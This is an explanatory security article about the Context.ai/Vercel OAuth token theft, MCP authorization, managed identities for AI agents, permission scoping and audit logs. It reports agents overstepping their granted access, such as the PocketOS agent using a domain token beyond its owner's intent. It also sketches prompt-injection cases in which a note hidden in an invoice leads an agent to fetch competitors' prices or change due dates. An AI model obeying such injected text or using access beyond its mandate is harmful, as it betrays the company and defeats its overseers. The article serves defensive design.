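CaMeL protects an agent while it works. But when someone connects an outside AI app to a company account, the app's maker usually keeps a token for that account, and a thief who copies the token can use it without fooling the agent. In early 2026 an intruder stole such tokens from Context.ai, a small AI company, and apparently used one to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers. The breach exposed passwords and keys belonging to some Vercel customers who had no direct relationship with Context.ai.

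### From an office assistant to customers' keys

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the product involved, AI Office Suite, which the company released in June 2025. Its agents helped users build documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and could also act in users' other applications if given permission. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a Vercel Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

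In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It did not conclude until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied OAuth tokens.

In its bulletin, Vercel (2026) sets out the rest of the chain:

1. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations.
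2. Through that account, the attacker got into the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
3. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment.
4. The attacker then listed and decrypted environment variables that belonged to customers.

An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep database passwords and keys for other services there. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading its value back. According to The Hacker News (2026), Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any sensitive values. The attacker could read variables that were not marked as sensitive. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) criticises Vercel for leaving the protection off unless a developer switched it on for each variable, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. Vercel soon made "sensitive"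 the default for new variables.

Vercel has never said how many customers the breach affected. It referred to a "limited subset" in its first notice, then found a small number of further accounts in a wider search of its logs. In CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says malware was also searching people's computers for keys to Vercel and other providers, so the Context.ai token may not have been the only way in. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

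### Where the two accounts differ

CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* observed that each company blames the other to some extent. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. Context.ai says that Vercel's "internal OAuth configurations" seem to have let an employee grant such broad permissions in Vercel's Workspace. Vercel's bulletin mentions neither the "Allow All" grant nor the company's own settings. The two accounts are compatible, since Context.ai lost the token and Vercel could probably have prevented the employee from creating it. Context.ai's statement is no longer on its website, according to NHI Mgmt Group.

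The companies also describe the break-in differently. Context.ai says the attacker used a token to *access* Vercel's Workspace, while Vercel says the attacker *took over* the employee's account. A token for reading mail and files does not normally let its holder sign in as the employee, so there was probably a step in between, which neither company has explained. Vercel also has not explained how the attacker got from the Workspace account into its own systems. Trend Micro suggests the route could have been single sign-on (where one login opens several services), credentials found in the employee's email or files, or another connected tool. Without these details, people setting permissions cannot tell which part of "Allow All" led to the breach.

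Published timelines of the attack also conflict. Trend Micro first dated the start of the intrusion to about June 2024, 22 months before Vercel disclosed it. A day later it corrected the date to about February 2026, two months before the disclosure. The February date comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock, which sells data about stolen credentials, found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month and stolen logins for Google Workspace and several other services. It called a link to the breach "highly probable", partly because it knew of no other infection at Context.ai.

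| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | The Vercel employee connects a company account | Neither company gives a date |
| February 2026 | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock; Context.ai's statement does not mention it |
| March 2026 | An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment | Confirmed by Context.ai, which calls the theft of tokens likely |
| Not published | The attacker enters Vercel's systems | Trend Micro puts this in March or April and marks it "confirmed", but Vercel's bulletin gives no date |
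| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | One customer's account |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel and Context.ai disclose the breach | Confirmed by both |

The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the key had never existed outside Vercel. If that is true, at least one stolen secret was in circulation nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

### How an OAuth grant works

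Suppose a clerk wants an outside AI assistant to find invoices in a company mailbox. The clerk clicks "connect", and six things follow.

1. **Request.** The assistant sends the clerk's browser to the email provider, along with the assistant's identifier and a list of the scopes it wants.
2. **Consent.** The clerk signs in to the provider with a password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. The provider shows the requested scopes, and the clerk accepts them.
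3. **Code.** The provider sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for tokens. A further check, called PKCE, ensures that only the program that started the request can make the exchange.
4. **Access token.** The assistant attaches this token to every request for mail. It typically expires after an hour or so.
5. **Refresh token.** When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token and gets a new one. The clerk doesn't have to do anything and sees no prompt.
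6. **Revocation.** The clerk or an administrator removes the assistant in the provider's settings, and the provider stops honouring the refresh token.

The clerk's password and second factor matter only at the consent step. After that, the provider accepts the token as proof that someone entitled to consent has done so. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that Google issues both tokens to the app, which stores them on its own servers. An intruder on those servers can copy every user's tokens at once. Renewing an access token usually also requires the app's own credentials, but the intruder may well find those on the same servers. The token often keeps working even after the clerk changes their password.

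The refresh token lets an app keep its access while the user is away, even after they have stopped using the app. An employee might try an AI product for one afternoon, never open it again, and leave its maker with access to their mail for a year. SecurityBrief UK notes that such connections are largely invisible to central security teams. Uninstalling the product or closing the account with its maker does not necessarily revoke the grant.

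Context.ai's shutdown in March had the same limitation. It could stop further theft from the servers, but Google would still accept any valid token the intruder had already copied. An app can ask Google to revoke the tokens it holds, but Context.ai has not said whether it did so.

A user may also have granted Context.ai access twice. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that the company's Chrome extension used a separate OAuth grant, which allowed it to read a user's Google Drive files. Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March. Vercel's bulletin included only the other grant's identifier, so an administrator who searched only for that identifier could have missed the extension's grant.

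### Deciding which apps employees may connect

Administrators can limit these choices. Google's Workspace console lists the outside apps employees have connected, and Hudson Rock describes how an administrator can search that list and revoke an app's access. Google also lets administrators block apps they have not approved. With that setting, the Vercel employee would have had to ask someone before connecting Context.ai, and that person might have questioned why a tool for making presentations needed every available permission.

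Companies usually check a supplier's security when they buy something, but Vercel had not bought anything from Context.ai. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* therefore calls this a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. Trend Micro recommends treating every connected app as a supplier, with a review before approval, periodic renewal and monitoring for unusual use.

For connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a company can now keep the list of permitted connectors in its identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. According to Model Context Protocol, consumers should control their own connections, but letting employees do the same leaves security gaps in a company. Its enterprise extension moves the decision to the IT or security team. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an administrator authorises a connector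 once and employees get access through their existing groups and roles. A company could, for example, give the invoice connector to the accounts department but not to the design team.

Model Context Protocol also presents the extension as a way to avoid repeated consent prompts, which is a real benefit because people quickly stop reading them. But the approved connectors are already in place when an employee first opens Claude, so people may have access to services they never use. Under least privilege, only the people who need a connector should receive it. The list also covers only AI applications that the company manages. An employee could still sign up for another product and approve its request on Google's consent screen, unless the Workspace settings prevent it.

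Regular reviews can catch problems that were missed when an app was approved. A reviewer can check who still uses each app, when it last made a request and whether it has used all its scopes. If nobody has used an app for, say, 90 days, the administrator can revoke its access, and anyone who still wants it can reconnect it. Setting an expiry date on the grant is safer, because a forgotten connection then stops working even if nobody reviews it. However, scheduled work may fail overnight when a grant expires, so someone needs a warning beforehand.

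### What MCP requires

The current MCP rules date from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and applies its rules to servers that an application reaches over the web. A server that communicates directly with an application on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its local environment, so how that machine stores secrets matters more.

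Under the specification, a server that refuses a request because it lacks a token should name the scopes needed, and the client (the AI application) should ask the user for only those. If the server doesn't name any, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, so if a developer publishes every scope the server has, clients that follow the specification would request them all.

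A client can request more permissions later, which the specification calls step-up authorization. Suppose the invoice agent starts with permission to read. When the clerk asks it to correct a due date, the server rejects the request and names the missing write scope. The client then requests a new token with both scopes from the authorization server, and the clerk can see on the consent screen what has been added and why. The clerk can judge this addition much more easily than a long list of permissions at installation.

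The client keeps the read scope to avoid an endless loop, which the software company WunderGraph described in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. A client that did not accumulate scopes would gain permission to write but lose permission to read, then ask to read again and lose permission to write. The July revision fixed this with an instruction for clients to combine the old and new scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this to long tasks, in which an agent may discover partway through that it needs more permissions.

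However, the step-up procedure only adds permissions. By the end of a long task, the agent may hold every permission it needed at any point, including write access for a correction it made hours earlier. Zhang and colleagues wanted each extra right to expire as soon as the action ended. A developer can get closer to that by starting every task with a new, minimal grant, but the clerk then has to consent more often.

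The specification is stricter about where a token may be used. The client must state which MCP server the token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one. Otherwise, if the clerk connected a malicious calendar server, its operator could present the clerk's token to the invoice server. For the same reason, a server that calls another service on the user's behalf must obtain a separate token and not pass along the one it received.

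Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that binding tokens to one server works only if the authorization server supports it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that many developers still leave out both the client's statement and the server's check. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

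Binding would not have stopped the attack on Vercel, because the stolen token was for Google and the attacker apparently used it at Google. Two other MCP rules deal with theft more directly. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens. For apps that cannot keep a secret, such as those that run entirely on a user's computer, they must also replace the refresh token each time the app uses it. If a thief and the app both try to use the same refresh token, the authorization server can notice the repeat. The replacement rule doesn't cover apps that keep their secrets on their own servers, as Context.ai did, although an authorization server can apply it to them too.

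### One label or the whole mailbox

Suppose the clerk's mailbox contains 40,000 messages, including 600 supplier invoices that a mail rule has labeled "Invoices". The assistant needs to read those 600, or 1.5% of the total.

Gmail has no scope that limits reading to the messages under one label. Its scopes distinguish between actions, such as reading and sending. (The scope with "labels" in its name lets an app create and rename labels.) To read the invoices, the assistant has to ask for permission to read the whole mailbox. The clerk or the company can narrow its access in other ways, which differ in what happens if someone steals the token.

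| Arrangement | What the assistant reads | What a thief could read with its token |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to the whole mailbox | Any of the 40,000 messages | All of them, and new messages as they arrive |
| The same access, with the assistant set to use only one label | The 600 invoices, if the app respects the setting | All of them, and new messages as they arrive |
| A scope for one label, if the provider offered it | The 600 invoices | The 600 invoices, and new ones |
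| A separate mailbox to which suppliers send invoices | Whatever arrives there | Whatever arrives there |

A thief with a stolen token that can only read the clerk's mail may still be able to take over the clerk's account at another service. If the token gives access to new messages, the thief can ask that service to reset the clerk's password and open the emailed link before the clerk does. A second factor at the other service may prevent this. Nobody has said that such a takeover happened at Vercel. Stolen access to the invoices alone would expose suppliers' prices and bank details, which could help with fraud, but no reset links.

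A setting inside the assistant reduces mistakes by the agent, but it restricts only the app and doesn't narrow the token's permissions. Someone who steals the token can send requests directly to the provider, which checks only the token. Read-only database connectors have the same weakness when the underlying role can write.

The separate mailbox is the best available option because the provider enforces it. But the company has to persuade suppliers to use the new address, and it must not register for other services with that address, or reset links will arrive there too. A company with programmers could also build a small server that holds the broad token and passes on only messages with the right label. The only thing worth stealing from the assistant's maker would then be access to that server. The company would have to protect the broad token itself, and a fault in the server could expose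 the whole mailbox.

Access to files is easier to limit. Google Drive offers a scope that covers only the files a user picks for an app and any that the app creates. With that scope, an assistant that writes presentations could access last year's slides but not the contracts in the next folder. If a provider offers such a scope and an app still requests access to everything, an administrator has a good reason to refuse the request.

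### What AI products add

No known step in the attack required a language model. The attacker stole tokens from a supplier and used them at the service that had issued them, which could also happen with a scheduling tool or an app for signing documents. The same thing had happened in August 2025, when attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attackers used these tokens to enter hundreds of customers' systems.

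The two thefts call for slightly different precautions. Companies had generally connected Drift on purpose, as part of their sales software, so requiring administrators to approve apps would not have kept it out. Narrow scopes would have limited what each stolen token could fetch, and prompt revocation would have shortened the time the thieves had. At Vercel, requiring approval might have prevented the grant, since the employee had signed up on their own.

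Blasco argues that AI products still increase the risk because they tend to hold many OAuth grants with wide scopes, and their makers are often young companies without mature security. The broad access follows from how agents work. A scheduling tool only needs access to a calendar, but developers who can't predict an agent's tasks are tempted to request every permission at the start. Agents that work unattended also need refresh tokens. The makers' immature security reflects the state of the market and may improve, and older software companies lose tokens too.

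Rauch also suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, because of their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems. Vercel has published no evidence for this, and an ordinary script can list variables quickly.

A broad grant to an agent also carries a risk of prompt injection, which mostly doesn't affect conventional apps. An attacker may be able to make the agent misuse its access by putting instructions in an email it reads, without breaking into the maker's servers. Approving the supplier and storing its tokens safely won't prevent this, but a narrow scope limits the damage from both prompt injection and token theft.

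## Giving agents managed identities instead of stored secrets

A narrow scope limits what a stolen token can do, but the token or key still has to be somewhere. Someone building the invoice agent can paste a key for the accounting service into the agent's standing instructions, source code or a settings file, and have the agent working within minutes. An agent with a managed identity needs no stored key, because the cloud platform gives it a short-lived credential.

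### Where a stored key can end up

A key in a prompt is text like the rest of the prompt, so the model can repeat it. A user might ask the agent for its instructions, or a supplier might hide such a request in an invoice. The developer can tell the model to keep the key secret, but the model may not follow that instruction.

Moving the key to a file helps less than it seems to if the agent can run commands. Allam (2026) explains in *How OIDC workload identity works* that such an agent can read any file or environment variable that the developer's own code can read. It may open the settings file while debugging a failed connection. The key then enters the model's context, goes to the model provider and ends up in the session log. This can happen without an attacker, and deleting the key from the file afterward leaves the other copies in place.

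An agent may also use a key for something its owner never intended, as the PocketOS agent did with a token for managing domains. Allam, whose company Trigger.dev runs background tasks for developers and offers an alternative to keys, adds that most keys last a long time and allow more than the job needs. A key shared by many services is hard to revoke, and sometimes nobody has a record of where it is used.

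The best recent counts of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub and sells tools for finding leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, probably in part because far more people were using those services.

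GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them still worked. More may work, because many kinds of secret can't be tested automatically. Postgres connection strings, which often include the database password, made up 14% of the secrets. A read-only connector gives little protection if its database password is on a public website and belongs to a role that can write.

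Developers often put keys directly in configuration files because they are following the instructions. According to GitGuardian, the documentation for MCP servers often recommends this. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* found in these files all the bad habits the company had earlier documented among software teams.

It is less clear whether coding agents make leaks more likely. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But people who use a coding agent may be less experienced or building software that connects to more services, and the comparison does not adjust for either. GitGuardian warns against attributing the gap simply to a failure of the tool, since a person decides what to publish.

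An agent on a developer's computer could find many more secrets than those in its own settings. In November 2025, malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 stole and published credentials. GitGuardian examined the data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. Most of the machines were automated build systems, so the numbers do not describe a typical laptop. Leaked secrets can also keep working for years. Of those that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

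### From a running program to a logged request

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a cloud platform and needs scanned invoices from a storage container, a named area for files. With a managed identity, four things happen.

1. **The platform verifies the program.** It started the program, so it can check where the program is running and under which account, without asking for a password.
2. **The platform issues a token.** The token is signed, names the program and the storage service, and expires soon.
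3. **The storage service checks the request.** It verifies the signature, the expiry time and that the token is meant for this service. It then looks up the agent's role and decides whether that role may read the container.
4. **The service logs the action.** The entry names the agent's identity, the file and the time.

AWS began previewing a new version of managed identities for agents in December 2026. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS compares the program's actual environment with a template before it issues a credential. The credential is either a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. An hour is much better than the years that many keys last, but it's still plenty of time for a thief to misuse a stolen token with a script.

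*Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026) describes how a Trigger.dev task specifies the service it needs to use and receives a token that identifies its organisation, project and environment. The token expires after five minutes. Because it identifies the environment, the service can give a test version fewer permissions than the live one. To revoke access, the customer changes a rule at the service and has no key to replace.

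The risk from a stolen token can last longer than the token's five-minute lifetime. In Arderne's example, the task exchanges its token for another short-lived token from Anthropic, which it uses to call the model. A thief who made the same exchange before the first token expired would hold a token whose lifetime Anthropic sets.

A laptop has no cloud platform to confirm the identity of its programs. Steele's demonstration tool instead uses App Attest, a macOS 27 feature that lets a server verify that a request comes from an unaltered copy of a particular app. An agent on the laptop therefore can't modify the app to misreport who is making a request, but the agent can still hide the signs the app uses to recognise it.

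### One container, opened in two ways

The company in this example keeps its invoices, contracts and payroll in three separate containers in one storage account. A developer could put the account's key, which opens all three, in the agent's configuration file, or give the agent a managed identity and a role that only allows it to read the invoices.

| | Account key in a configuration file | Managed identity with a role for one container |
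|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Read, change or delete files in all three containers | Read the invoices |
| A hidden instruction to fetch payroll files | The storage service returns them | The storage service refuses |
| A copy left in a session log | Opens everything until someone replaces the key | Opens the invoices until the token expires |
| How to withdraw access | Replace the key in every program that uses it | Remove the agent's role |
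| What the storage log names | A key that several programs may share | The agent |

The first two differences come from the narrow role, not from the managed identity. An agent with a managed identity would still have broad access under AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to AWS's policies, counts 3,061 permitted actions. These include reading any file in any storage container, some stored secrets, and the settings of small cloud programs, where developers often keep credentials. Unless the company has other restrictions, an agent with this policy could read the payroll files and might find a key that lets it write.

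Even with a managed identity, an agent that can run commands on the machine may be able to request a token from the platform, just as the surrounding program does. That would be a short-lived token for the invoices, so this matters much less than the agent finding the account key.

### Services that accept only a key

Some services cannot check a platform's token and only accept an API key. In that case, a separate program can keep the key and make the call, so the agent doesn't have to hold the key.

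Suppose the invoice agent needs credit ratings from a service of this kind. The agent sends the separate program a request for one supplier's rating and authenticates with its managed identity. The program checks that the agent is allowed to request ratings, attaches the key, calls the credit service and returns only the rating. The agent never receives the key, so the key cannot appear in the model's output or the session log.

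The separate program can also allow less than the key does. If the key lets its holder order expensive reports as well as look up ratings, the program can leave out the ordering function. PocketOS could have used such a program to let its agent change domains and nothing else, even though Railway did not offer tokens that narrow.

A credential vault gives weaker protection than a managed identity. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* describes a vault that encrypts keys and tokens and releases them only to an authorised agent that proves its identity. In an AWS example, the customer specifies which agent may fetch an API key. The vault keeps keys out of source code and configuration files, but AWS's developer kit retrieves the key and passes it to the agent's code, so the key is present in the agent's program while it runs. Whether the model can reach the key depends on how the developer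 built the agent.

The program that makes the calls becomes an obvious target because it may hold the keys for many agents. It also has to identify who is making each request. According to Teleport, which sells access-control software, the gateway AWS offers for agents' tools doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool by default. Everyone's requests then run under one shared role, and the log doesn't show who made which request. If that role has permissions a clerk lacks, the clerk can use them by asking the agent, which makes the tool a confused deputy.

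Trend Micro is similarly worried about credentials stored on an MCP server, because the server may not apply its own roles. In theory, Trend Micro prefers that the client get an OAuth token from a vault when needed and supply that instead. This is a good choice if the service supports OAuth, but if the service only accepts a key, the separate program is safer as long as it checks the caller and the request.

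### Agent identities at Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft provides identities for agents through Entra, its system for managing logins. AWS provides them through a service called AgentCore Identity, and the December preview adds identities for agents and other programs to AWS's main permission system.

In Entra, each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The identity has its own identifier and name, but Microsoft says it has no credentials and relies on the blueprint to obtain tokens. A company could create 20 invoice agents from one blueprint and still tell them apart.

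This does not always remove the stored secret. Semperis, which sells security products for Microsoft's login systems, lists three kinds of credential a blueprint can use. One is a client secret, which is in effect a password, and someone who steals it might be able to get tokens for every agent made from the blueprint. The other two are certificates and federated credentials, where Entra trusts a token from another platform. Only federated credentials let the company avoid storing a secret or private key itself. Permissions need the same care because, according to Microsoft, OAuth permissions that an administrator grants to a blueprint go to all its agents.

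AWS creates an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent on AgentCore. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* adds that customers can create identities by hand for agents that run elsewhere, and can give one agent several identities for different environments. The agent uses its identity to get a token that gives it access to credentials in the vault.

The two companies' documentation differs most on who is responsible for an agent and how to stop it.

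| | Microsoft Entra | AWS AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | At least one sponsor, with an optional owner | No owner among the details that AWS lists for each identity |
| Suspension | A sponsor or owner can disable the identity, but of the two only an owner can re-enable it | No disabled state in AWS's list of features; a customer can withdraw the agent's permissions |
| Deletion | A sponsor or owner can delete the identity, and an owner can restore it after a "soft" deletion | No recovery of a deleted identity in AWS's list of features |

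Microsoft describes a sponsor in Entra as the person or group accountable for an agent, and an owner as the person or program that handles the technical side. A group can't be an owner. One advantage of dividing the roles this way is that more people can stop an agent than can restart it. For example, a sponsor in the accounts department who sees the invoice agent behaving oddly can disable it without knowing how it authenticates, but must then persuade an owner to restart it.

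People change jobs, so a named sponsor may be out of date within a year. EntraDiff, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, lists new policies that can require sponsors to be reconfirmed periodically and set a minimum number of them. It also records a warning that if a software maker disables a blueprint everywhere, agents in its customers' organisations may fail too.

AWS customers can cover some of this themselves. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes companies past the most basic stage as giving each agent its own role, with consistent names and labels. A label could name the agent's owner. The guidance warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it gets an "access denied" error, without checking whether the agent should have attempted the action. It also says annual reviews are too slow for agents.

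Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity the same from task to task and make its extra permissions temporary. A new identity for each task would make it harder to follow one agent through the logs. Microsoft also advises teams to have, and practise, a shutdown procedure that cancels the agent's tokens. Disabling the identity alone may stop new tokens from being issued but leave an old one working for an hour.

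All of this is product description and advice, not measured results. Similar parts have different names in the two designs. NIST, the US standards agency, is studying which identity standards suit agents.

### Acting as itself or for a user

An agent that sorts incoming invoices every night acts under its own identity, with its own permissions, because no person requested the run. When a clerk asks it which invoices are overdue, the agent acts on the clerk's behalf, and AWS says the clerk's permissions must limit what it does.

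OAuth handles the two cases differently. For the nightly run, the agent authenticates directly to the accounting service and receives a token with no user involved. For the clerk's request, the clerk signs in and consents, as in the "connect" procedure for a mailbox. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* describes a token that identifies both the agent and the user, so a service can base access on both.

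AWS warns that letting an agent take on the user's role instead gives it all the user's permissions for the whole session and makes it impossible to tell the two apart in the log. Amazon's engineers reportedly ran Kiro this way before the Cost Explorer interruption. AWS's documentation is not quite consistent about impersonation. Its terminology page says that agent identities avoid impersonating users, but its feature list describes an "impersonation flow" in which an agent uses credentials provided to it. Customers should therefore check what each integration does.

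A system can also log the user's name without applying the user's limits. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that an older setting let AWS services record the user without considering them when deciding whether to allow a request. The newer setting, which AWS recommends, records the user and considers them in that decision. Under the older setting, the agent could read contracts that the clerk is not allowed to see, and the log would still correctly show that it acted for the clerk.

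According to Microsoft, many teams never decide which identity their agent uses. The question then comes up during an incident, when investigators need to know who approved an action and under what authority.

### The overlap of three sets of permissions

KBY Technologies quotes AWS as saying that companies are giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That is a sensible upper limit, but a finance director's agent would still be able to do a great deal. A stricter rule is that an agent should only be able to do what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

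effective access = user ∩ agent ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, or intersection, of the sets. Suppose the clerk asks which supplier invoices are overdue and still unpaid. A complete answer would need the invoices, the payment terms in the contracts and the company's bank statements. Each of the three sets contains three permissions:

| Permission | Clerk | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
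| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Correct due dates | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read contracts | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read bank statements | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

Reading invoices is the only action allowed by the task, the clerk's permissions and the agent's own limit. If the system ignored the task, a note hidden in an invoice could get the agent to change a due date. If it ignored the clerk's permissions, the clerk could learn the contents of contracts by asking the agent. If it ignored the agent's own limit, the agent could read the bank statements, which the company had decided to keep from it.

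The rule limits what the agent can do. It can list the invoices that look overdue, but it has to tell the clerk that it could not check the contracts or payments. The company may decide to add access to bank statements to the agent's permissions, but it should not solve the problem by dropping one of the three checks.

The permission sets have to specify records as well as actions. If the clerk may read only one department's invoices, "read invoices" in the resulting set covers only those invoices, even if the agent can serve the whole company.

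Two of the sets, the operator's and the user's, already exist in most companies. Surapani and colleagues point out that neither can replace the other, because an operator may offer tools that a given user has no right to use, and a user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids. The task's set is harder to define, because someone has to work out what a request in ordinary language requires. The nightly run has no user whose permissions could narrow the agent's access, so the agent's own role should contain only what it needs to sort invoices.

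The accounting service also needs enough information to apply the rule. Microsoft says each service should check roles and scopes on every call, rather than rely on the software directing the agent to have done so. If the service receives only the agent's identity, it can enforce the agent's permissions but not the clerk's.

### What the log can and cannot establish

Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and the user the agent acted for. It also recommends a shared reference number to connect entries from different systems. Without one, an investigator may find a deletion in the accounting service's log and have no way to tell which conversation caused it.

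Steele published an actual AWS log entry from his tool, recorded on 1 December 2026. It answers most of the questions an investigator would ask:

| Question | Steele's log entry |
|---|---|
| Who was the user? | "aidan" |
| Which agent was it? | Amp, a coding agent |
| Which session? | The number of the Amp thread |
| Which computer? | Its serial number |
| Under which role? | `agent-creds-demo` |
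| What did the caller do? | It asked AWS whose credentials it was using |
| How did the tool recognise the agent? | From environment variables |
| What led the agent to do it? | Not recorded |

Microsoft says that the activity logs for Graph, its interface to services such as email and files, do not distinguish agents from other identities. They list an agent identity as an application, and an agent with its own user account as a user. An administrator has to compare the activity logs with the sign-in logs to identify which entries belong to agents.

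Better logs would not fill in the last row of the table. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to fetch a competitor's invoices and include the prices in its answer. The agent requests them with a valid token that identifies the agent and the clerk. The clerk, the agent and the task all have permission to read invoices, so the accounting service returns them. The log entry would look the same if the clerk had wanted the search.

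Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They distinguish a record of who delegated authority to whom from a record of where each piece of content came from. A managed identity supplies much of the delegation record but doesn't track where content came from. To block the request for the competitor's invoices, the system would need a record that the request originated in a supplier's note, which is the kind of information CaMeL's labels are meant to keep.

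An investigator can sometimes reconstruct what happened. The session number in Steele's entry leads to the agent's conversation, where the supplier's note would be visible if the company kept the full text. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless for this, because it omits the tool calls and the decisions to allow them. But a full log contains everything the agent read, including any key it came across, so the company has to limit who can open it.

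## Setting permissions for each task: research systems and their test results

An agent's role must cover every task the agent might receive, so it almost always allows more than any single task requires. Companies accept the same compromise for employees because adjusting their access for each task takes too much time. But an agent's task normally arrives as text that software can read, and several research groups have built systems that use that text to set permissions automatically.

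### Excess and missing permissions

Such a system can make two kinds of mistake. Excess permissions are those it grants although the task does not need them. Missing permissions are those the task needs but the system does not grant. If N is the set of needed permissions and G is the set of granted ones, then:

excess = G \ N and missing = N \ G

The backslash means "without". Suppose the invoice agent's role has ten permissions, and a clerk asks the agent to email a list of overdue invoices to the head of accounts. The task needs three of the ten: reading invoices, looking up staff addresses and sending internal email. Suppose a prediction system grants four permissions. Two are needed, reading invoices and sending internal email, and two are not, reading contracts and sending email outside the company. It leaves out the address lookup, which the task also needs.

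| What the agent gets | Granted | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole role | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| The system's prediction | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly what the task needs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The prediction grants two of the seven unneeded permissions (29%) and omits one of the three needed ones (33%). Both rates are needed to judge a system, because granting no permissions would reduce the first to zero and granting all of them would do the same for the second.

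### Predicting permissions from the request

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A fixed list sets the maximum permissions for agents in each department. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) predicts from the task description which of 15 permissions the task needs. A few written rules then remove risky combinations. These checks run before the agent starts, and a separate service issues credentials only for the remaining permissions.

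The 600 test requests come from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. They describe work at an invented company with six departments. A language model labelled the permissions each request needs, and an expert's independent labels matched the model's almost completely.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The classifier is based on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, and took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics card. For comparison, Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a far larger general-purpose model, the same task and six examples.

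| Result on 100 requests | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one excess permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with at least one missing permission | 21% | 11% |

Noyan prefers the smaller model for security because an attacker can exploit an excess permission but not a missing one. However, neither model met the standard Noyan set before the experiments. It required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they needed and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) be at least 90%. The best attempt used a fixed list to decide on external email and left the rest to the classifier. It reached 94% precision, but 18% of tasks lacked a permission.

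Noyan gives each of the 15 permissions one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. In the paper's main result, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points held by an agent with every permission, and the limits and classifier together removed 84.4%. This is good evidence that a role leaves an agent with a lot of access it doesn't need for the task at hand. But removing a permission the task needs also raises the score, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. With both the limits and the classifier, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed.

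A better classifier might not help much. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all excess grants, and Noyan attributes this to the permission's breadth, since it covers both harmless and sensitive records. Splitting it into narrower permissions would make each mistake less serious, but the classifier would have more permissions to tell apart.

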